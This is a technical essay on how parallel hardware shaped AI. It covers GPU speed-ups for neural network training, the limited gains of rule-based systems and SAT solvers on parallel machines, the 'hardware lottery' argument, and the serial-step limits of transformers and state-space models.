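Training needs more precision than running a trained network. Steinkraus and colleagues tested a graphics card that worked with 24-bit numbers. Networks trained on it made about twice as many mistakes as networks trained on a CPU, but when they ran a trained network on the card, the results were identical to the CPU's. They attributed the extra mistakes to the weight updates, which are often tiny compared with the weights. The card kept 16 bits for a number's digits, so adding an update smaller than roughly a hundred-thousandth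 of a weight left the weight unchanged. Thousands of these updates could be lost, even if together they would have changed the weight significantly. A common solution is to multiply low-precision numbers but store the weights at higher precision.

A trained network can run on very short numbers. Dally describes an Nvidia test chip that ran BERT, a language model, on 4-bit numbers with negligible loss of accuracy. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the chip stores a separate scale factor for each small group of numbers.

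### The early GPU experiments

Researchers began running neural networks on graphics cards before CUDA made the cards easy to program. Oh and Jung's network searched pictures for text, using an 11 × 11 window to decide whether each pixel belonged to a letter. It took 11.7 seconds on an unnamed CPU and 0.53 seconds on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro. On the card, preparing the data as textures took 0.47 seconds and the matrix multiplication took only 0.03. They used the card only to run the network after training.

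Steinkraus and colleagues wanted to speed up training as well, since training a handwriting recogniser took weeks. They rejected several other machine learning methods, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, because they access memory too often. Neural networks looked much more suitable, as long as the weights stayed on the graphics card. Even then, the slow connection between the CPU and the card was a problem for small networks. Training does about three multiplications and additions per hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output layer) for each input number sent to the card, so they estimated that a network needed at least 300 hidden units to keep the card busy.

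An Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra GPU trained a neural network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times as fast as ordinary code on a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4. But Intel's tuned mathematics library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which cut the GPU's advantage to a factor of 1.5. With 200 hidden units, the tuned CPU was faster than the GPU. Chellapilla and colleagues found a similar pattern for convolutional networks, with speed-ups of 2.4 to 3.0 times from a tuned CPU library and 3.1 to 4.1 times from a GPU.

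CUDA and newer cards brought much larger reported gains. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They kept the weights on an Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card, and sent examples to it in large groups. The card was up to 72.6 times as fast as a dual-core CPU running a highly tuned matrix library. They estimated that it could train a network with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. The networks they found in earlier papers had fewer than 4 million weights.

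Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of GPU to train networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used an old training method and plain fully connected layers, but made the networks much larger than usual and trained them on slightly distorted copies of the digits, so images rarely repeated. Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours. It misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35%, compared with the previous best published error rate of 0.39%. They reported that the GPU ran the main training steps 40 times as fast as a CPU, and suggested that progress in hardware may matter more than in algorithms.

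| Study | GPU | Comparison | Work | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung | Radeon 9700 Pro | Unnamed CPU | Running a text detector | 20 |
| Steinkraus and colleagues | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 3 GHz Pentium 4, ordinary code | Training a digit recogniser | Up to 3.3 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues | Card with pixel shaders | Ordinary CPU code | Convolutional networks for character recognition | 3.1–4.1 |
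| Raina and colleagues | GTX 280 | 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU, tuned library | Training deep belief networks | 12.9–72.6 |
| Cireşan and colleagues | GTX 280 | 2.66 GHz Core 2 Quad | Training digit recognisers | 40 |

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet on two gaming GPUs in five to six days. It won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and GPUs soon became the standard hardware for training neural networks.

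### How much of the speed-up came from the GPU

Intel engineers doubted the large speed-ups. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), Lee, Kim and colleagues ran 14 highly parallel calculations on a GTX 280 GPU and Intel's quad-core Core i7-960, with code tuned for each. On average, the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast. For matrix multiplication it was 3.9 times as fast, at 364 billion FLOP/s compared with 94 billion. The CPU was faster on two tasks, sorting and a physics calculation whose threads often had to wait for each other.

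These results fit the roofline model. On two bandwidth-bound calculations, the GPU was about five times as fast, close to its advantage in memory bandwidth. On matrix multiplication and two other compute-bound calculations, it was 2.8 to 4 times as fast, roughly in line with its advantage in peak arithmetic speed.

Intel had an interest in the outcome, and Computerworld's *Battle lines drawn over parallel processing* pointed out that the GTX 280 was by then an older card. But Lee and colleagues left out the time to move data to and from the GPU, which favoured the GPU. They blamed the higher figures in other studies on comparisons with weak processors and on untuned CPU code. Their CPU ran matrix multiplication at 92% of its peak speed, which ordinary code rarely approaches.

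Raina and colleagues used a good CPU library, so untuned code does not obviously explain the 72.6-fold speed-up. Their timings for a million training examples suggest an explanation. The last two columns divide each time by the number of weights.

| Weights | CPU time | GPU time | Speed-up | CPU time per million weights | GPU time per million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 s | 39 s | 12.9 | 843 s | 65 s |
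| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 | 712 s | 44 s |
| 36.9 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 | 2,539 s | 37 s |
| 45.1 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 | 2,781 s | 38 s |

Raina and colleagues' GPU speed-ups were greater for larger networks mainly because the CPU slowed down. Between the second network and the largest, the CPU's time per weight nearly quadrupled, while the GPU's fell by 13%. The paper's explanation, that GPUs handle large matrices more efficiently, therefore accounts for only a little of the increase. A well-tuned matrix multiplication should not slow down that much on a CPU, so the cause was probably something else in the CPU program, such as data no longer fitting in the cache.

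Their CPU also had two cores instead of four. If each core could do as much arithmetic per clock cycle as a core in Lee and colleagues' processor, tuned code on the GPU should have been about eight times as fast. The speed-ups of 13 and 16 for the smaller networks are within about a factor of two of that.

The 40-fold figure from Cireşan and colleagues has a different explanation. They trained on one example at a time, so each layer multiplied a matrix by a vector, and memory bandwidth limited the speed. Their forward step read data at 115 billion bytes a second, about 80% of the card's maximum. The Core i7-960 could move 32 billion, so well-tuned code on it could have run at roughly a quarter of the GPU's speed. Their own CPU was older and its memory was slower, but probably not ten times slower. They decided that using several cores was too difficult and that the CPU's four-wide arithmetic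 instructions would not help enough, so the CPU code in their comparison probably used neither.

For large matrix products, a GPU of that period was about four times as fast as a good CPU. The rest of the larger speed-ups came from comparing GPUs with older CPUs and slower CPU code, but that was the code many researchers had. The best digit network took five days to train. It would have taken about 19 days at a quarter of the speed and more than six months at a fortieth.

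Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A single Core i7-960 multiplying matrices at 94 billion FLOP/s would have needed 58 days, about ten times as long as the two GPUs took. One training run was possible without a GPU, but researchers usually train many versions of a network before one works well, and they can try far more of them if each takes a week instead of two months.

### Google's 16,000 cores

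Google showed that CPUs alone could train a very large network. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images from the internet. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total. Without labels, some of the network's units learned to respond to particular objects, such as human faces.

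A year later, Coates and colleagues repeated the experiment with a similar network of 1.8 billion weights. They used three machines with four GTX 680 cards each, and training took a couple of days. The network's best face-detecting unit correctly judged whether a picture contained a face 88% of the time, compared with 65% for guessing. In *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay on how hardware shapes research, Hooker (2020) lists the equipment as two CPU cores and four GPUs, but Coates and colleagues report 12 GPUs in machines with eight CPU cores each.

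The GPUs' arithmetic speed cannot explain how 12 of them did the work of 16,000 CPU cores, or more than 1,000 cores each. At the speed that Lee and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication, 16,000 cores could do about 376 trillion FLOP/s. Twelve GTX 680s could do about 12 trillion. Google's cores may have been slower than the ones in that test, but together they almost certainly had several times the arithmetic capacity of the GPUs, and much of the cores' capacity must have gone unused.

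One likely reason is the time it takes to coordinate 1,000 machines. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying 250 million weights between two machines takes at least 8 seconds over an ordinary network connection, while a GPU can process a training image with a neural network of that size in milliseconds. They used much faster connections, and they needed only three machines because each GPU did so much arithmetic.

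They also changed the network to suit the GPU. In Google's design, each unit took input from a small window of the image and had its own weights, so the weight matrix was mostly zeros. Their first program for this kind of matrix reached only 300 billion FLOP/s on a card capable of more than a trillion. They then arranged the units in blocks of 128 that all took input from the same window. Each block could be computed as an ordinary matrix multiplication without the zeros, which nearly tripled the speed.

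With 16 machines, Coates and colleagues could train a network of 11 billion weights in about three days, but it worked no better than the smaller network. Its best face-detecting unit was slightly less accurate, at 86.5%, and its best units for cats and upper bodies were also worse. The researchers suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

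## Why symbolic AI gained less, and whether that decided its fate

In the 1980s most AI research was symbolic, and researchers hoped to speed it up with parallel computers, but the results disappointed them. A neural network requires millions of calculations that do not depend on each other and that the programmer can identify in advance. In a symbolic program, the next step often cannot be determined until the previous one has finished.

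### A small rule-based program

Many expert systems were production systems, which repeatedly apply if-then rules to a list of facts. In each cycle, the system finds the rules whose conditions the facts satisfy, chooses one and carries out its action, which changes the facts.

Suppose a warehouse has a production system with 100 rules, including these:

1. If there is an order for an item, and the item is on shelf S, add the fact "fetch from S".
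2. If there is a fact "fetch from S", and a cart is free, send the cart to S.
3. If a cart is going to S, and S is in a locked room, request the key.

Lamps are on shelf 4, shelf 4 is in a locked room, and cart 1 is free. An order for a lamp comes in.

| Cycle | New fact | Rule it triggers | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order for a lamp | Rule 1, with S = 4 | Add "fetch from shelf 4" |
| 2 | "Fetch from shelf 4" | Rule 2 | Send cart 1 to shelf 4 |
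| 3 | Cart 1 is going to shelf 4 | Rule 3 | Request the key |

If each rule had its own processor, 99 of the 100 processors would be almost idle in each of these cycles. The cycles also cannot overlap, because each depends on a fact that the previous one creates.

More orders would give the processors more to do, but the orders can conflict. If two orders reach rule 2 together and only one cart is free, the program must not act on both. It therefore has to finish matching, choose one, and update the facts before it goes on.

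Some of the matching can be done in parallel. To find the lamp's shelf, 10,000 processors could each compare the order with one of 10,000 stock records. But a good serial program keeps an index and finds the shelf in a step or two, so the other processors wouldn't help.

Memory causes another delay. The order might hold the address of the item's record, which holds the address of the shelf's record, which holds the address of the room's. The program cannot start each read until the previous one has returned. At 400 ticks a read, following the three addresses takes 1,200 ticks with hardly any arithmetic. A GPU could work on other orders while it waits, if there are enough of them. But 32 threads following different chains read from scattered places, and the chip cannot combine those reads into a few wide ones. The threads also soon take different branches and have to run in turns.

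Some rules also take longer to check than others. If nine rules take one millisecond each and another takes ten, checking them all takes 19 milliseconds on one processor and still takes ten milliseconds on ten processors.

### Tenfold instead of a thousandfold

Researchers initially expected parallel machines to run production systems 100 to 1,000 times as fast, according to *Seminar* (Gerlach, 1986), a notice for a talk by Anoop Gupta of Carnegie Mellon University. Gupta's simulations showed only about a tenfold speedup. *Parallel Algorithms and Architectures for Rule-Based Systems* (Gupta, Forgy and colleagues, 1986) gives three reasons: each change to the facts affects only a few rules, those rules need very different amounts of work, and the program makes only a few changes before all the processors have to wait for each other.

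Gupta, Tambe and colleagues (1988) confirmed the general picture on a real machine in *Parallel Implementation of OPS5 on the Encore Multiprocessor*. They ran programs in OPS5, a widely used rule language, on a computer with 16 processors, and spread the matching, which takes about 90% of the running time, over as many as 13 processes. Their matching method, Rete, was already efficient because it stores partial matches from earlier cycles and processes only the facts that have changed.

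| Program | Task | Rules | Speed-up from compiled C code, one processor | Speed-up from 13 matching processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | Routing wires on a chip | 637 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| Rubik | Solving Rubik's Cube | 70 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Tourney | Scheduling a tournament | 17 | 24.6 | 2.4 |

Replacing the standard Lisp version with compiled C code sped up all three programs more than adding processors did. Gupta and colleagues warned that other researchers had been comparing fast parallel programs with the slow Lisp version. Some later GPU studies made a similar comparison, using untuned CPU code as the baseline.

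The best speed-up in the study, with a different way of sharing data, was 12.4-fold for matching alone. If the other 10% of the work did not overlap with the matching, the whole program would run only 5.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

In Weaver, chains of dependent steps limited the speed-up. In one cycle with about 300 small tasks, as many as 66 were available at once, but for the last quarter of the cycle there were only a few at a time, because each had to finish before the next could begin. In Tourney, a few rules had conditions with no variables in common, so the program had to pair every fact that met one condition with every fact that met another, and the processes queued for the same part of memory. Rewriting two of these rules raised the speed-up from 2.7 to 5.1.

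*Scalability in Production System Programs* (Acharya, 1994) reports that Gupta's detailed analysis of six programs put the limit on speedup at 20- to 30-fold, however many processors a machine had. Acharya attributes this limit to frequent waiting. Many cycles contained fewer than 125,000 instructions, or about 250 tasks of 500 instructions each, so in those cycles three-quarters of the processors on a 1,000-processor machine would have no task.

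But the limit depended on how people wrote the programs. Acharya designed a rule language in which programmers state which matches the computer can act on at the same time. In simulations, programs in this language ran up to 115 times as fast on 200 processors, and larger sets of facts often gave larger speed-ups. Some of the test programs were unusually well suited to parallel processing, such as the Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid follows the same rules.

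Wu, Miranker and Browne (1994), in *Toward Semantic-Based Exploration of Parallelism in Production Systems*, found that speed-ups in real systems had stayed at about tenfold after a decade of research. They thought programmers should supply information that the rules leave out. For example, one rule raises the salary of every underpaid member of a team. The computer can safely handle all the teams at once if nobody belongs to two of them, which the programmer may know but which isn't in the rule. Their own tests came close to proportional speed-ups on about 12 processors, but an artificial delay stood in for the matching, so the tests show only that the scheduling method worked.

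### What the theory of unification implies

Logic languages such as Prolog, and many theorem provers, rely on unification, which means finding values for variables that make two expressions identical. Unifying likes(x, Ben) with likes(Ana, y) sets x to Ana and y to Ben. Unifying pair(x, x) with pair(y, Ana) first makes x equal to y, then sets x to Ana, so y must be Ana too. In longer expressions, these consequences can form long chains.

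Dwork, Kanellakis and Mitchell (1984), in *On the Sequential Nature of Unification*, proved that unification is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a serial computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. A parallel computer with enough processors can solve some of these problems much faster, in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the size. P-complete problems are the hardest in P to speed up this way, because a fast parallel method for any one of them would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. If some problems in P have no such method, as is usually assumed, then unification has none.

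Dwork and colleagues concluded that parallelism cannot significantly improve on the best serial methods for unification, except when only one of the expressions contains variables. In that case, the number of parallel steps grows as the square of the logarithm of the input size. For an input of a million symbols, that is about 400 steps, times a constant. Matching an OPS5 rule against stored facts is closer to this easier case, since the facts contain no variables.

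The theorem is about the worst case and an enormous number of processors. Vitter and Simons (1986) showed that a moderate number can still help with unification if the expressions have many connections per symbol. With V symbols, E connections and P processors, the number of steps falls from about E + V to about E/P + V log P. For a million connections and 100 processors, the speed-up is about 60 times with 1,000 symbols, ignoring constants, but there is no gain with 500,000 symbols.

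P-completeness also applies to neural networks, so it does not distinguish them from symbolic programs. Computing the output of a circuit of AND and OR gates is P-complete, and a unit in a neural network can act as either gate. In theory, then, evaluating a network of arbitrary depth is just as hard to speed up with parallelism. In practice, networks have thousands of units in a layer and far fewer layers, so each serial step contains a lot of parallel work.

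### Parallel SAT solvers

More recent evidence comes from SAT solvers, which engineers use to check designs for chips and software. A SAT solver searches for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. It guesses a value and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and records a new condition, called a clause, to avoid repeating the guesses that led to it.

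If no solution exists, the solver has to prove it. The basic step in such a proof, resolution, combines two clauses into a third. For example, it derives "b or c" from "a or b" and "not a or c". The proof ends when the solver derives a contradiction. Many steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

Katsirelos, Sabharwal and colleagues (2013), in *Resolution and Parallelizability*, calculated how quickly a limited number of processors could carry out such a proof with perfect scheduling. They found that the structure of the proofs limits the speed-up even then. They also noted that the best parallel solvers in competitions at the time exchanged little or no information between processors. Most of the gain came from running different solvers, or different settings, on the same problem.

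This finding applies to the proofs that current solvers produce. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018) points out that it may not apply to formulas with a solution or to solvers that divide the search into separate parts. *Solving SAT By Computing A Stable Set Of Points In Clusters* (2025) proposes a different kind of proof, made of many local checks, and argues that it would be easier to divide among processors.

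*Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud* (2022) used 80 problems to compare Mallob, a parallel solver running on up to 2,560 cores, with Kissat, the best serial solver in a 2020 competition.

| Cores | Problems Mallob solved within 300 seconds | Median speed-up over Kissat |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 44 | 10.5 |
| 160 | 52 | 12.1 |
| 640 | 60 | 23.4 |
| 2,560 | 65 | 26.0 |

Each median covers the problems solved with that number of cores, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The median speed-up with 2,560 cores was 26, about 1% of what perfect scaling would give. Harder problems sped up much more, with a median of 363 on the 12 that Mallob solved and that took Kissat at least 2,560 seconds.

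Mallob's cores share clauses, and it solved fewer problems when this sharing was restricted. But with 400 separate problems to solve on the same machine, running Kissat on each did better for most of a two-hour test than an idealised schedule that ran Mallob on one problem at a time. A flexible version of Mallob, which divided the cores among the problems and gave more to those that remained unsolved, did better than both.

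### Symbolic programs that suited parallel machines

Some symbolic work is easy to divide. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with 480 special-purpose chips, which searched different parts of the tree of possible moves. Together they examined about 200 million positions a second. Some of this work was unnecessary, because the result of searching one move lets a serial program skip many alternatives that a parallel program may already be searching. Deep Blue's designers estimated that the full machine was only 8% to 12% efficient, which is still equivalent to about 40 to 60 perfectly used chips.

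The company Thinking Machines introduced the Connection Machine in the mid-1980s. It had up to 65,536 very simple processors that all carried out the same instruction. Danny Hillis designed it for AI programs that search large networks of facts. Each processor could hold one fact, and a single instruction could test every fact. Researchers also used the machine to train neural networks.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, built parallel inference machines with up to 512 processors and a logic language to run on them. On suitable problems, one of its theorem provers sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. By the time the project's main phase ended in 1992, ordinary workstations had become so fast that there was little demand for special machines. Thinking Machines went bankrupt two years later. Hooker attributes the company's failure to the end of its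 government funding, and argues that special-purpose computers in general had too few customers to pay for new chips.

GPUs have given symbolic programs another chance, and the hardware is much cheaper because other customers already pay for its development. In the warehouse, for example, a GPU could match 100,000 orders with their shelves in a single operation on two tables. Lobster, a 2025 system from the University of Pennsylvania, translates logical rules into such operations and can run them on the same GPU as a neural network that supplies the facts, such as which objects are in a picture.

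SAT researchers have tried two ways of using GPUs. *GpuShareSat* (2020) leaves the search on the CPU and uses the GPU to decide which clauses to share. *A Study of Parallel Continuous Local Search* (2026) examines methods that replace true-or-false variables with numbers on a continuous scale. The solver can then follow slopes towards a solution, as in neural network training, and try many starting points at once. This gives the GPU regular arithmetic, but a failed search does not prove that no solution exists.

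Parallel hardware therefore helps a symbolic program when many facts need the same operation, or when a search has many large branches. It helps much less with a long chain of deductions. Expert systems usually had a few hundred or a few thousand rules and made only small changes in each cycle, so they gained relatively little from parallel hardware.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, by the 1960s and rediscovered it twice by the late 1980s. They had also combined it with convolutional networks by 1989, but neural networks became widely accepted only after researchers began training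 them on GPUs.

Hooker argues that hardware held neural networks back and had earlier helped symbolic AI. CPUs could run rule-based programs reasonably well, and the main AI languages, Lisp and Prolog, suited logic much better than matrix arithmetic. Hooker also lists the Connection Machine and the Fifth Generation computers as hardware designed for symbolic work, but the Connection Machine was used for neural networks too, so hardware was not neatly divided between the two approaches.

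A rough calculation supports the first part of the argument. A 25-megahertz Intel 486 from 1989 could do at most about 25 million arithmetic operations a second, and in practice did far fewer. Even at the maximum rate, training AlexNet on it would have taken about 600 years.

| Hardware | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|
| Intel 486 (1989), at an optimistic speed | About 600 years |
| Core i7-960 (around 2010), with tuned code | 58 days |
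| Two gaming GPUs (2012) | 5–6 days |

Progress in neural networks did have to wait for faster hardware, but most of the improvement came from ordinary CPUs. They became almost 4,000 times as fast at this work, and moving to two GPUs made it another ten times as fast. A faster clock accounted for a factor of about 128 in the CPU speedup, and doing more arithmetic in each clock cycle accounted for the rest. Dennard scaling helped neural networks long before its end pushed programmers towards parallel chips.

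Better evidence for the lottery comes from competition between neural networks. Hooker describes capsule networks, which were designed to help image-recognition programs better represent how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of their steps are not matrix multiplications. This put researchers who wanted to test them on a large scale at a disadvantage before anyone knew how well they would work. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, points out that the lottery can speed up progress by concentrating work on methods that already run well, while delaying methods that might eventually do better.

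None of this shows that symbolic AI would have kept its lead on different hardware. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on other machines, and the essay gives no example of a symbolic method that failed for lack of suitable chips.

### The timing objection

The decline of expert systems came too early for the end of Dennard scaling to have caused it. Companies began to lose interest in the late 1980s, and sales of special computers for running Lisp collapsed at about the same time. But single-thread performance kept growing by more than 50% a year until about 2004. Growth of 50% a year would have made a serial program from 1988 run about 650 times as fast by 2004, without any changes to its code.

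According to Acharya, better algorithms, compilers and hardware had made rule-based programs several orders of magnitude faster by 1994, and companies were starting to put rules into ordinary databases. Rule-based programming survived as one tool among many, but it was no longer the main route to AI.

The larger problem was that people had to write the rules. Experts often cannot say exactly how they make a decision, and a new rule can interfere with old ones. If each rule takes an hour to write and check, a million rules take about 500 years of full-time work. A faster processor runs the rules faster but doesn't shorten the time needed to write and check them.

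In machine translation, hand-written linguistic knowledge lost ground before GPUs had any role. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Google presented results from a translation system trained on more than a trillion words with over a thousand processor cores. The system used counts of how often phrases occurred, not a neural network, and its translations kept improving as it received more text. Researchers spent years trying to add grammar and meaning to such systems, but according to the paper, none of this work had a lasting effect on Google's system. New hardware did play a part when neural networks replaced phrase counts about a decade later.

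Defenders of a hardware explanation can reasonably reply that an early decline does not rule out a later revival. Symbolic AI might have recovered after 2005 if its programs had kept getting faster, as neural networks did after their own unpopular periods. This is possible, but the 650-fold gain before 2004 produced no such revival, and SAT solvers improved greatly after the stall, largely because of better algorithms.

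The second reply is that computers could have removed the bottleneck by learning the rules from examples. Programs that do this exist, but they have to search through huge numbers of possible rules, and much of that search is irregular. If processors had suited this work as well as GPUs suit matrix multiplication, learned rules might have become a serious rival to learned weights. This is hard to test because speed was not the only difficulty. Such programs also need someone to choose the symbols used in the rules, which is difficult when the input is a photograph or a sound recording.

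### If Dennard scaling had lasted

Leakage ruled out Dennard scaling to 2012 with ordinary transistors, but it is possible to estimate what programs lost when it ended.

There were about four process generations between 2004 and 2012. Under Dennard scaling, each would have made the clock 1.4 times as fast, so together they would have made it 3.8 times as fast. The number of transistors would have grown 16-fold, and Pollack's rule suggests that a single core using all of them would have done four times as much work per clock cycle. Such a core would have been about 15 times as fast overall. Extending the earlier growth of 52% a year gives a higher figure, 28 times, because designers before 2004 had raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed.

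Real cores became 4.6 times as fast on standard tests over those eight years. Dally's more cautious estimate of 5% a year would make them about 1.5 times as fast.

| Imagined growth, 2004–2012 | Speed-up of one core | Advantage over a real core, by test scores | Advantage over a real core, by Dally's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard scaling and Pollack's rule | 15 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Earlier trend continues | 28 | 6 | 19 |

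A serial symbolic program in 2012 would therefore have run between 3 and 19 times as fast as it did. That is about as much as the OPS5 programs gained from a rewrite in C, and much less than the 650-fold gain that had failed to save expert systems. A chess program whose work grows sixfold with each extra move it looks ahead could have looked one or two moves further.

Neural networks would also have gained. If a quad-core CPU had been 3.3 to 6 times as fast, training AlexNet on it would have taken about 10 to 18 days instead of 58. Researchers would have had less reason to learn GPU programming, but GPUs would have improved too. Unlike a single core, a GPU can use nearly all its extra transistors for more arithmetic units. With 16 times as many units and a clock 3.8 times as fast, its peak speed would have grown about 61-fold, four times the single core's gain.

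The gaming market had already made GPUs cheap and parallel before clock speeds stalled, so neural networks would probably have moved to them even if clock speeds had kept rising, perhaps a few years later. The end of Dennard scaling made the move more urgent and took away speed gains that serial programs could not easily get another way. After 2012, companies could keep giving neural networks more computation by buying more chips. Someone running a long chain of deductions could buy the fastest core available, but adding a second core would hardly have helped.

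## Where serial steps still limit neural networks

Neural networks also have steps that must run one after another. Layers run in order, each weight update starts from the previous one, and a language model has to finish one word before it writes the next. Parallel hardware favoured the networks with the shortest chains of these steps, so it influenced which neural networks succeeded as well as how neural networks fared against symbolic AI.

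### Recurrent networks and transformers

Until 2017, the usual network for text was a recurrent network, which reads a passage one token at a time. It summarizes what it has read in a list of numbers called the hidden state, and calculates each new state from the previous state and the next token, so it cannot process the 1,000th token until it has processed the first 999.

A GPU can still work on many passages at once, but memory limits how many long ones fit in a batch. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) pointed this out in *Attention Is All You Need* and proposed the transformer, which has no hidden state. In each layer, an operation called self-attention compares every token with the tokens before it and takes a weighted average of their numbers. The averages in one layer do not depend on each other. During training the whole text is already available, so the network can predict the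 second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, in a single pass.

The table gives their comparison for one layer, a text of n tokens and d numbers per token, leaving out constant factors.

| Layer | Operations | Operations that must happen in order | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Self-attention | n² × d | 1 | 1 |

With 512 numbers per token, as in the basic transformer model, a recurrent layer needs about ten times as many operations as a self-attention layer to process a 50-token sentence. For a 100,000-token document, self-attention needs nearly 200 times as many as the recurrent layer. On long texts the transformer does far more arithmetic but takes fewer serial steps, which is a good tradeoff on a GPU.

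The transformer also needed less computation than recurrent networks on short sentences. The basic model trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs and scored 27.3 on a standard test of English-to-German translation. Google's earlier recurrent system had scored 24.6 with about seven times the training computation. Vaswani and colleagues also expected the transformer to learn links between distant tokens more easily, because the paths between them were short.

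### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Researchers later found ways to train recurrent networks in parallel. State-space models restrict each update to a linear one, which multiplies the old state by something and adds something. Two such steps combine into one of the same kind. For example, "multiply by 2 and add 3" followed by "multiply by 4 and add 1" is the same as "multiply by 8 and add 13". A chip can therefore use a parallel scan, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 steps in ten rounds. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) used this method, as did *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the best-known model of this type.

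Older recurrent networks also apply a curved function to the state at every step, so no short formula covers two steps. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by guessing all the hidden states at once. It replaces the curve near each guess with a straight line, solves the resulting linear problem with a parallel scan, and repeats from the improved guesses. Three rounds were enough for the networks in the paper, though in the worst case the method needs as many rounds as there are tokens.

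Danieli and colleagues' parallel training method ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step program. They simplified the networks' internal connections to limit the extra arithmetic, then trained recurrent networks with 7 billion weights that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. This is good evidence for a hardware lottery among neural networks, because much of the older recurrent designs' disadvantage came from how slowly they trained.

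Many recent models combine recurrent layers with self-attention. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, three linear recurrent layers alternate with one full self-attention layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). One version has 60 layers, 15 of which use full self-attention.

### What a single pass cannot compute

The design that lets transformers train in parallel also limits how many serial steps they can perform. For example, a text might describe five numbered balls in a row and list swaps between positions: first and third, third and fifth, fourth and second, and so on. To find where ball 5 ends up, a recurrent network can store the current arrangement in its hidden state and update it after each swap. A transformer with 100 layers receives all the swaps at once but has only 100 rounds to combine them, however long the list is.

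Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can compute in one pass only what a shallow circuit can compute. The longest path through a shallow circuit stays the same length as the input grows, though the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length. The gates can count, for example by testing whether at least half their inputs are 1. Complexity theorists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any network as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all later results also place single-pass transformers in TC⁰.

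Mamba and similar state-space models have the same limit, even though they look recurrent. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves this and tests it on a problem much like the ball-swapping one. With a fixed number of layers, neither transformers nor these state-space models learned to solve it, while a simple recurrent network needed only one layer. A state-space model modified so that each token could change how the numbers in the state mixed also solved it with one layer, and it still trained in parallel.

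These results depend on the assumption that shallow circuits can't track the balls, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The theorems also concern exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, so a deep enough network may handle every list that people actually give it. The required depth grows slowly, because swaps can be combined in pairs, as in a parallel scan. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can solve such problems if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the list adds only a fixed number of layers.

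In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) consider harder problems, which even circuits whose depth grows as a power of the logarithm of the input size would be unable to solve. They compare easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. They hypothesize that progress on many important tasks, including physical simulation, planning and mathematical reasoning, will require more serial steps, not just more parallel computation.

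In one example, a network with 8 layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units. Compared with a baseline of 4 layers of 256 units, doubling the depth helped more than making each layer 16 times wider.

The theory supports the hypothesis less strongly in everyday use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem that is serial in the worst case can still have shortcuts in most real cases, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. They argue that mathematics questions are serial largely by comparing them to evaluating a circuit, but a school problem with six dependent steps fits easily into a network with dozens of layers.

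### Writing out the steps

A transformer can get past the single-pass limit with a chain of thought, in which it writes intermediate steps before its answer and takes each new token back in as input. For the ball problem, it can write down the arrangement after every swap. Each arrangement depends only on the previous one and one swap, which is little enough work for a single pass. The written text stores the arrangement between passes, as a hidden state would, but a thousand swaps then take at least a thousand passes.

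Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing is needed:

- If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once, including the ball problem.
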